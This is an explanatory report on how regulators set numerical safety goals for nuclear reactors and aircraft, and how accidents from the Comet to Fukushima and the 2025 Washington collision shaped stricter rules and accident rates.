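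The older measure, large release frequency, still applies to new reactors. Under a 2012 decision, large early release frequency replaces it by the time they first load fuel.

The staff also tried to update the policy statement itself. At a workshop in 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, while industry representatives feared that a fundamental goal for core damage would create a much stricter standard. The commissioners approved some of the changes in principle in 2000 but refused to issue the revised statement in 2001, and the 1986 text remains in effect.

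### Expectations for new plants

The NRC said repeatedly that it expected new designs to be safer than old ones, but it did not set a stricter core damage goal. The utilities set one through the Electric Power Research Institute, asking reactor makers for a core damage frequency of no more than 10^-5 per reactor-year, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. The institute called this a "quantitative investment protection goal", which is close to Starr's 1981 argument that owners have their own reasons to avoid a meltdown.

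Its separate goal for the public was that any accident more frequent than 10^-6 per reactor-year should expose a person half a mile away to less than 25 rem. The industry had voluntarily adopted a criterion much like the one AEC staff suggested in 1973.

In 1990 the commissioners praised the industry's figure of 10^-5 but refused to make it a requirement. They did approve a goal that containment in new light-water reactors should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents.

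In 1988 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended a core damage frequency below about 10^-4 per year of operation for existing plants and no more than about 10^-5 for future ones. It also said that measures to manage accidents and limit their effects should make large radioactive releases at least ten times rarer than core damage. The group's advice is not binding, but many regulators now use similar figures.

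For new plants, Canada's regulator adopted 10^-5 for core damage and 10^-6 for large releases, while Canadian operators use limits ten times higher for older plants. The regulator defines a large release as more than 100 terabecquerels (100 trillion radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137, a radioactive substance that can make land uninhabitable for decades. Fukushima released roughly 100 times that amount. The caesium-based definition covers lasting contamination, which the American measure of early releases leaves out.

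| Source of the goal | Core damage, existing plants | Core damage, new plants | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| International advisory group | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | Large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage |
| NRC | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | Large early release: 10^-5 |
| American utilities | None | 10^-5 | 25 rem or more at half a mile: 10^-6 |
| Canada | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | Large release: 10^-5 for existing plants, 10^-6 for new ones |
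| Japan | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | Containment failure: 10^-5; more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 10^-6 |

All of the figures are per reactor-year, but the same figure can be stricter in one country than in another, because countries differ in which hazards the calculation must include and how they use the result.

British regulators start from the risk to a person rather than the state of the reactor. The Health and Safety Executive's report on the tolerability of risk set the highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public from any large industrial plant at 1 in 10,000 a year. It set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for a new nuclear power station and considered a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. The nuclear regulator's current principles also cover large accidents. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, including later deaths from cancer, they set an upper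 level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million a year.

The two American health objectives add up to 2.5 × 10^-6 a year, one-fortieth of the highest risk that HSE would tolerate. This does not make the American policy 40 times stricter, because the British figure is an upper limit for the people most at risk, while the American figures are goals for an average neighbour. British operators below the limit also remain under the ALARP duty, whereas an American plant that meets the goals has no equivalent general duty to reduce its accident risk further.

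### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had proposed numerical safety goals before the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the government had not formally adopted them and they had little force. In 2003, a panel of the country's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed that a plant should add no more than about one in a million to its neighbours' yearly risk of death. In 2006, the panel set corresponding limits of about 10^-4 per year for core damage and about 10^-5 per year for containment failure.

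Japanese reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima accident. If each had a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 14 percent, so Fukushima alone does not show that Japanese plants missed the goal. The accident does cast serious doubt on the much lower frequencies that utilities had calculated, mostly without accounting for tsunamis.

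The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced the discredited regulators in 2012, used the 2006 figures as its starting point. In 2013 it added a goal that a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, excluding terrorist attacks. The new goal was a response to the harm Fukushima had done. The authority treats it as a target, not a condition for restarting a reactor. For restarts, its reviewers check that the calculated release would stay under 100 terabecquerels in selected severe accidents, which doesn't require estimating how likely those accidents are.

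Japanese specialists still disagree about how to use the numerical goals. Zheng and colleagues propose arranging them in a hierarchy, as the American advisory committee did in 1987. They warned that utilities might tailor their assessments to a strict target, which could happen in any country that makes a calculated frequency a condition for operating.

### Numerical measures in the new American rule

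Core damage frequency suits water-cooled reactors with solid fuel but makes less sense for some newer designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules for any type of reactor. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older rules, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

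The health objectives seemed to suit such a rule because they concern deaths rather than the condition of a reactor core. From 2020, staff drafts required applicants to show that their plants would meet them. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, notes that this would have made the objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. White worked for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors and had urged the NRC to drop the requirement. White objected, among other things, that applicants would in effect have needed a detailed PRA even if another method could show that their design was safe.

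The commissioners rejected the staff's requirement. Commissioner David Wright voted to let each applicant propose its own measure of risk, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency, the frequency of a large release or something new. The final provision, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR, contains no number and requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives" acceptable to the NRC.

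The numbers have moved into guidance, much as the FAA's figure of 10^-9 appears in an advisory circular rather than a regulation. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), its draft guidance on acceptable measures and objectives. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 and largely based Part 53 on still compares the combined risk of all accidents with the 1986 objectives, expressed as 5 × 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-6 a year. The method also plots each type of accident by frequency and radiation dose, much as Farmer's 1967 line related frequency to the amount of iodine-131 released. The NRC cautions that the line on the method's plot is not a regulatory limit.

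Leaving the number out gives designers flexibility and lets the NRC change its expectations without rewriting the rule. But outsiders may find it harder to tell whether two plants have met the same standard. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) asked the NRC to allow qualitative measures as well as quantitative ones, which would make such comparisons even harder.

Part 53 also drops the older requirement that safety systems work despite the failure of any single component. The NRC's *Part 53* explains that the requirement ignored how much each component matters to the overall risk, and that risk evaluations, defence in depth and monitoring of plant performance replace it. The FAA, by contrast, kept its rule against catastrophic single failures alongside the numerical limit in 2024. Without such a rule, safety depends more on the quality of the risk evaluation, especially for designs with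 little operating experience.

### Whether the goals made plants safer

Much of the American evidence suggests that the goals described what plants already achieved, at least according to risk estimates. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had estimated the core melt frequency at 5 × 10^-5, half the 10^-4 that the advisory committee proposed five years later. During the trial of the 1983 draft, NRC staff found that the goals would generally have led to the same decisions in several past cases, though this depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. In 1990 the commissioners reported that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required. They added that this might or might not mean their regulations were too strict.

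The goals have had more influence on changes to plants. The NRC can order improvements beyond what it considers adequate protection only if they increase safety substantially and justify their cost. Under its guidelines, a cut in core damage frequency of 10^-4 or more counts as clearly substantial. A plant already at 5 × 10^-5 cannot make a cut that large, so NRC staff have a weaker case for requiring improvements there. The commissioners intended something like this. In 1990 they described the goals as guidance on "how far to go" when proposing safety improvements, so the goals limit the regulator as well as giving the industry a target.

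Owners who want to change their plants face a similar test. Under guidance that the NRC proposed in 1997, the owner of a plant with a core damage frequency above 10^-4 or a large early release frequency above 10^-5 should propose only changes that lower the plant's risk or leave it the same. Owners of safer plants can give up some safety margin. The NRC (1997) also used the goals to judge which calculated increases in risk it could accept, partly so that owners could shed unnecessary burdens.

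Numerical goals are most likely to have changed engineering in new designs, because the utilities asked for a core damage frequency of 10^-5 before reactor makers had finished those designs. But the goal cannot fully explain the results, since Westinghouse's calculated frequency for the AP1000 is about 20 times lower than the utilities asked for.

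## How accidents led to stricter rules

After an accident, regulators usually require specific equipment, tests, training or procedures. These requirements can make accidents less frequent even though regulators rarely change the numerical risk target.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can blame the regulator as well as an airline or manufacturer. It cannot write rules, so it sends recommendations to the FAA, which must reply within 90 days but may refuse them. If the FAA agrees, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or modify aircraft already in service. It can also change its regulations, which normally means publishing a proposal, estimating costs and benefits, and answering public comments. New design standards usually apply only to future types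 of aircraft, so existing types can keep flying with a known fault unless the FAA separately orders a retrofit.

Cost objections can delay a remedy for years. In July 1996, a fuel tank exploded on a TWA Boeing 747 off New York, killing 230 people. That December, the NTSB recommended that the FAA consider filling the empty space in fuel tanks with nonflammable gas. Industry advisory groups concluded in 1998 and 2001 that this would cost far more than it was worth. FAA engineers then developed a simpler system. The FAA required one in 2008 and gave airlines about nine more years to finish modifying existing aircraft.

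The United States has no equivalent board for reactor accidents. The NRC investigates events at the plants it regulates, and only the worst accident, at Three Mile Island, led to a separate presidential inquiry.

### The Comet and metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland modified the other Comets to address every cause its engineers thought of, which did not include metal fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The Boeing 737 MAX likewise kept flying after its first crash because the remedy seemed sufficient.

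Investigators put a used Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The fuselage split at the corner of a squarish window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Yet de Havilland's own test fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000.

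According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the testing explains much of the difference in fatigue resistance between the test fuselage and the Comets in service. De Havilland had previously pressurized the same fuselage to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been pressurized that way.

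British rules of 1948 already required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". In the summer of 1953, months before the Elba crash, regulators began publishing requirements for fatigue tests of pressurised fuselages. In 1956 they added that manufacturers must do these tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. The target did not change, but manufacturers needed better evidence that they met it.

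Rules for preventing fatigue failures kept changing after the Comet investigation. American rules began to let manufacturers choose between a "safe-life" structure, whose parts airlines replace before cracks are likely, and a "fail-safe" one, in which the remaining parts carry the load if one breaks. In 1977 a fatigue crack brought down a Dan-Air Boeing 707 whose tail Boeing had designed to be fail-safe. The FAA then required "damage tolerance", under which manufacturers work out how cracks grow and schedule inspections to find them in time. A timeline in the FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) shows that safe-life design remained an option only where inspection was impractical.

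In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps between them so that a tear would open only one panel. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one that results from an engineering belief that was reasonable and well founded but wrong. Such accidents are likely to recur until engineers correct the belief, and engineers learn something new from them. The FAA did not issue a general rule on the kind of widespread cracking that had weakened the Aloha aircraft until 2010.

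### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft. A controller knew that both flights expected to cross the same line at the same altitude and time, but had no duty to warn them. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time.

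Congress approved more money for radar and controllers. In April and May 1958, two more airliners collided with military jets, killing 61 people in all. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration) and put it in charge of airspace for civil and military aircraft. Neither Congress nor the new agency set a maximum probability for collisions.

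The government had begun planning a new system before the Grand Canyon collision. In February 1956, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan how to modernise the country's aviation facilities, and in 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. The collisions probably determined how quickly Congress acted and how much it spent, but officials already knew that faster aircraft and heavier traffic had outgrown the old system.

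### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost pressure at once while the cabin above remained pressurised, so the floor between them partly collapsed and damaged the control cables beneath it. The pilots managed to land.

On 6 July, the NTSB recommended a lock that would make it physically impossible to move the outside handle to its closed position unless the locking pins were fully engaged. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the hold, so that a lost door would put less pressure on the floor. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), FAA staff had started preparing a mandatory directive, but the head of the agency spoke to the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division and they agreed it was unnecessary. Douglas instead issued service bulletins, which airlines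 did not have to follow.

On 3 March 1974 the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The aircraft had left the factory without one of the recommended modifications, although its records showed the work as complete. The official report found that the risks had already been evident after Windsor and that "no efficacious corrective action had followed" (Accidents Investigation Branch, *Conclusions TC-JAV*, online copy, 2008).

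The FAA issued its first mandatory order about the door three days after the Paris crash. The order did not fully meet the NTSB's 1972 recommendation, because it required modifications from bulletins that Douglas had issued before that recommendation. Douglas had offered a better lock since October 1973. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), sent on 22 March, the NTSB asked the FAA to make that lock compulsory. It also asked for a better inspection window, because its staff had found the locking pin hard to see even with a flashlight. In 1975 the FAA ordered changes to wide-body airliners so that their floors could survive a sudden loss of pressure below them.

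The crash added almost no technical knowledge, because the Windsor accident had already shown how the door failed, what happened to the floor and how to fix both. But after the crash, it was no longer defensible to leave the fixes voluntary. In February 1989, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door after a similar delay, and nine passengers were killed. The NTSB found that Boeing and the FAA had failed to correct the problem promptly after an earlier door opening, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*.

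### The 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on a route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore of the Potomac would be only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Controllers normally had to keep such aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, but those minimums did not apply if a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to avoid it.

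The FAA already had data showing the danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on the two main routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). FAA rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any. The FAA also had a system for spacing out arrivals that might have eased the controllers' workload. It had been in place at the regional control centre for at least ten years, but nobody had activated it, and in February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money.

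The NTSB had also repeatedly recommended ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA responded to one of these recommendations by saying that its existing requirements were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation, this equipment would first have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The system they had gave a less specific warning about 20 seconds before impact, and by design it gave no instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground.

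The FAA closed the route to most helicopters immediately after the collision. On 11 March the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters away when airliners were using the runway, and two days later the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. The FAA made wider restrictions permanent on 23 January 2026. *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) cites the risk of another collision as the reason for skipping the usual advance public comments.

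Four days later the NTSB approved 50 more recommendations. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause. The board also blamed the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet, and the Army for not telling pilots about errors in their altimeters.

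A general requirement for ADS-B In needed more negotiation. In November 2026, House and Senate transportation leaders agreed on the civil provisions but not on military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). On 7 December they announced a compromise covering both. It would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on it.

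The NTSB called the risk on the helicopter route "intolerable" and the FAA called it "unacceptable", but neither gave a maximum collision rate. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft systems did not cover this danger, because both aircraft were working largely as designed.

### Three Mile Island

The accident of 28 March 1979 began when the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Misled by another instrument, they also thought the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

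The central sequence of the Three Mile Island accident had happened before. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a similar valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer of both reactors warned that the same mistake could uncover a core at higher power, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Yet the sociologist Charles Perrow made Three Mile Island the leading example of a "normal accident", in which small faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. Downer accepts this account and argues that such accidents teach engineers little, because the same combination is unlikely to happen again.

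The NRC focused its response on people and information. Plants had to show operators the actual position of relief valves, review the layout of their control rooms, and add an adviser with engineering training to each shift. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they had identified the cause. Operators trained more on simulators, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. From 1980 the NRC also required emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of each plant and measures to protect food and water within about 50 miles.

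Three Mile Island is the clearest case of an accident helping to produce official numbers, the NRC's 1986 safety goals. The agency's action plan after the accident had called for quantitative goals where feasible, according to the NRC's *Task V.A*. The equipment and training requirements came before the goals and did not depend on them. The NRC did not issue a general policy on using PRA until 1995, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

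### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had disabled some safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods. In RBMK reactors like Chernobyl's, power could rise when cooling water turned to steam, and graphite sections of the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as the rods entered the core. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists had seen this effect of the rods during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 but had not corrected it.

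Soviet engineers then modified the other RBMKs. They changed the control rods, made shutdown faster, added material that absorbs neutrons, and used more highly enriched fuel so that steam would increase the power less. Western reactors did not have the same flaws, and the NRC concluded in 1989 that it did not need to change its regulations immediately.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted one convention on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and another on providing assistance. Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 to review one another's plants. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments submit reports on their safety measures for other governments to review, but the convention sets no maximum accident frequency.

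American advisers proposed a core damage figure of 10^-4 in 1980. International advisers recommended the same figure in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, and the accident may have helped to spread it.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded its diesel generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres, although a 2008 calculation for the company had given a height of up to 15.7 metres. In December 1999 a storm had already flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, after which the French raised their flood defences.

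Japan's new regulator required stronger protection against tsunamis, more backup power, and equipment for managing a meltdown. It also added a numerical goal for releases of caesium-137, which is the most direct case of an accident changing a numerical safety target.

The NRC did not change its safety goals, but in March 2012 it ordered plant owners to provide portable pumps and generators that could keep fuel cool after a plant lost its normal and backup power. It also ordered better vents for reactors like those at Fukushima and asked every plant to re-examine its flood and earthquake risks.

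Some of these protections had precedents that were not responses to a meltdown. In 1988 the NRC required plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power, usually for four or eight hours, because risk assessments had shown that such blackouts were an important cause of core damage. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, it also required plans for keeping fuel cool after large fires and explosions, and plants bought portable pumps for that purpose. Fukushima showed that a blackout could last for days and affect several reactors at once.

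The commissioners rejected some of their staff's proposals. In 2012 the staff recommended filters on the vents to trap radioactive material. The filters' calculated benefits did not cover their cost, but the staff argued that they would strengthen defence in depth. The commissioners declined to order them. In 2019, by three votes to two, the commissioners dropped a proposed requirement that the portable equipment withstand floods and earthquakes as severe as the new estimates, which were higher than the original ones at some plants.

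### What accidents added

The automatic-landing target of 1961, Farmer's curve of 1967 and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 came from attempts to judge technologies that people had too little experience with. These were the main numerical methods, and they did not begin with the accidents that people usually credit.

Accidents led to stricter requirements in different ways. Engineers learned from the Comet and Aloha accidents that some of their beliefs about fatigue were wrong. The Grand Canyon collision brought money and political support for a reform already under discussion. The Paris and Washington accidents mainly added urgency, because officials already had enough information to act.

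The sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had preceded them. Downer objects that such warnings may stand out only in hindsight, since any complex system produces countless minor faults that lead to nothing. This is a good reason not to blame people for missing a blocked filter or a hidden indicator light. The objection is less persuasive for the DC-10, because investigators had identified both the fault and the remedy before anyone died.

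Case histories also exaggerate the role of accidents, because when a regulator acts on a warning and no accident follows, historians have no disaster to study. The 1988 blackout rule shows that calculations can lead to a requirement without an accident, but nobody can know how many meltdowns it prevented.

### Whether operators have fewer accidents afterwards

A new rule does not prove that safety improved. Comparing an airline's record in the year of a crash with its record the year after is also misleading. Suppose an airline has a constant one-in-ten chance of an accident each year. After a year with one accident, its expected number for the next year is 0.1. This looks like a 90 percent improvement, even though the risk has not changed.

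*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined the accidents and incidents of US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes make airlines search more deeply, whereas a run of similar failures encourages simple explanations such as pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly among specialised airlines. Airlines with a broader range of operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

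*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown at American nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident. A before-and-after comparison of a whole industry cannot easily separate the accident's effect from that of growing experience. Shutdowns are also easier to study than meltdowns because they are far more common, but they measure the danger only indirectly.

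*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) found that the worldwide rate of nuclear accidents and incidents costing more than $20 million fell significantly after Chernobyl, to about 0.003 per reactor-year, or roughly one a year for 400 reactors. But after Three Mile Island, moderate losses had become less common and the largest losses more extreme. Operators may have learned to prevent ordinary failures without reducing the worst ones as much, though the finding about the largest losses depends heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima.

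The best evidence on whether companies learn from each other's failures comes from *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016). It used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline statistically with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it was not. The study cannot rule out every other change in the industry as a cause, but the finding on near misses fits what happened at Washington, where pilots and controllers had come to treat close passes between helicopters and airliners as routine.

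## Why airline accident rates fell while the design target stayed the same

The risk of dying on an airline flight has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s, according to worldwide figures from Barnett and Reig Torra reported by MIT News. The design target for a catastrophic system failure has stayed at one in a billion per flight hour.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the previous period |
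|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7-fold |

In the last period, the risk fell fast enough to halve in less than ten years. The improvement looks small only because the period is five years long.

Flying was becoming safer before anyone set a numerical target. The world's airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and Downer estimates in *Book Review* that the same rate per mile would now mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which used Boeing's data. The 1959 rate is imprecise because it comes from a small number of flights. British regulators did not write the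 Concorde standard until 1969, so the standard cannot explain that fall.

Barnett and Reig Torra's measure divides passenger deaths by boardings, so a passenger with one connection faces the risk twice. It includes deaths from deliberate attacks and deaths in airport terminals. It leaves out an estimated 4,760 deaths worldwide from Covid-19 that spread on aircraft between March 2020 and December 2022, most of them among people who caught the disease from passengers after the flight.

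The average also combines countries with very different risks. In 2018–2022, the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings in each of the two safer groups of countries. In the remaining countries, it was 36.5 times that of the safest group, or about one per 2.2 million, which was slightly higher than the worldwide average in 1998–2007. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers grouped countries by their safety records, but chance is unlikely to explain one this large. Airlines in all three groups flew aircraft designed to much the same target.

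Annual passenger deaths have also fallen, which a lower accident rate per flight does not guarantee when traffic is growing. According to Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*, about 1,000 passengers typically died each year before 2000. The yearly average fell to 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in 2020–2024, though the pandemic reduced traffic in some of those last years.

### What one crash does to a yearly figure

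On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Whether 2025 looks like a good or bad year for airline safety depends largely on this accident.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, counts accidents on scheduled commercial flights. Deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and then to 387 in 2025, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. Excluding the Air India crash, there were 127 deaths in 2025, fewer than in 2024.

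Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). That works out to about one death per 13 million passengers, close to the 2018–2022 rate, or one per 39 million excluding the Air India crash. These comparisons are rough because ICAO's death total includes people on the ground.

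The main sources disagree on how many fatal accidents occurred in 2025. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has the widest coverage. Boeing and Airbus left out the Air India crash because investigators had not yet established its cause. ICAO counted four fatal accidents, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*.

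| Source | Coverage | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg, including cargo | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights | 4 | 387 |
| Boeing and Airbus | Larger, mostly Western-built jets, including cargo | 3 | 83, including 16 outside the aircraft |

As a result, Boeing's table of aircraft types still credited the 787 with no hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair.

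IATA (2026) also publishes a "fatality risk", which counts each accident as the share of people on board who died, regardless of the aircraft's size. It nearly tripled, from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Multiplied by the number of flights, these rates are equivalent to losing about 2.3 aircraft with everyone on board in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The Air India crash accounts for only one of the 6.6, so the increase also reflects several smaller accidents with few or no survivors.

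None of this is good evidence of a change in the underlying risk. IATA's average is six fatal accidents a year, and at that rate chance alone would produce between two and eleven in about 96 percent of years. Longer periods are more informative. IATA counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows a 60 percent fall in the fatal accident rate between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025.

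### How much of the fall the target could explain

The one-in-a-billion target applies to failures of an aircraft's systems, and most fatal accidents have other main causes. Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025. Six were losses of control in flight, and another six were runway excursions or bad landings. Boeing classifies only five mainly as failures of an engine or another component.

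Sorting each accident into one category is somewhat arbitrary. The Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash counts as a component failure, but the Lion Air crash does not, even though it had the same fault. Including Lion Air would bring component failures to six, or about a fifth of the total. Even if the design target had prevented all six, about four-fifths of the accidents would still have happened.

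The small number of these accidents may also explain why regulators saw no need to tighten the target. Jets flew 78 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing. If they averaged 60 million hours a year over the decade, which included the pandemic, six accidents work out to about 10^-8 per hour. British regulators had allowed a rate ten times higher, 10^-7, for all of an aircraft's systems together. Better systems therefore did contribute to the fall in deaths, but manufacturers made them safer than the target required.

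### Evidence for each technical cause

Barnett attributes the fall to technology, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) has the most detailed figures on technology. It divides jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. For the two oldest generations, the table shows the last average before they largely left service.

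| Generation | New features | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Early autopilots; dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

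Most of these differences reflect both the aircraft and the period in which they flew. First-generation jets flew mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, with poorer radar, training and weather forecasts. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is fairer, since both averages cover the decade to 2025. But airlines with more money may both buy newer aircraft and train their crews better.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, and it classifies the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as third-generation. All three fatal accidents it counted in 2025 involved third-generation jets. One collided with a helicopter, one veered off a runway and struck a vehicle, and one lost an engine. Electronic flight controls would not obviously have prevented any of them.

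Jet engines replaced piston engines, which had many more moving parts and failed more often. But the poor safety record of 1959 shows that the new engines did not make flying safe by themselves. Turboprops now have 3.7 accidents per million flights and jets about one, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of jet engines, because turboprops also have turbine engines and often fly to smaller airports with fewer landing aids. Before a twin-engined airliner may fly routes up to three hours from an airport, the FAA generally expects its type of engine to shut down in flight no more than once in 50,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate directly against service records, unlike the design target of one in a billion.

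Damage-tolerant structures rely on planned crack inspections, whose effect on the accident rate is hard to measure because structural failures cause only a small share of accidents. Only three of Boeing's 31 fatal accidents are classed as non-engine component failures, including the Ethiopian crash.

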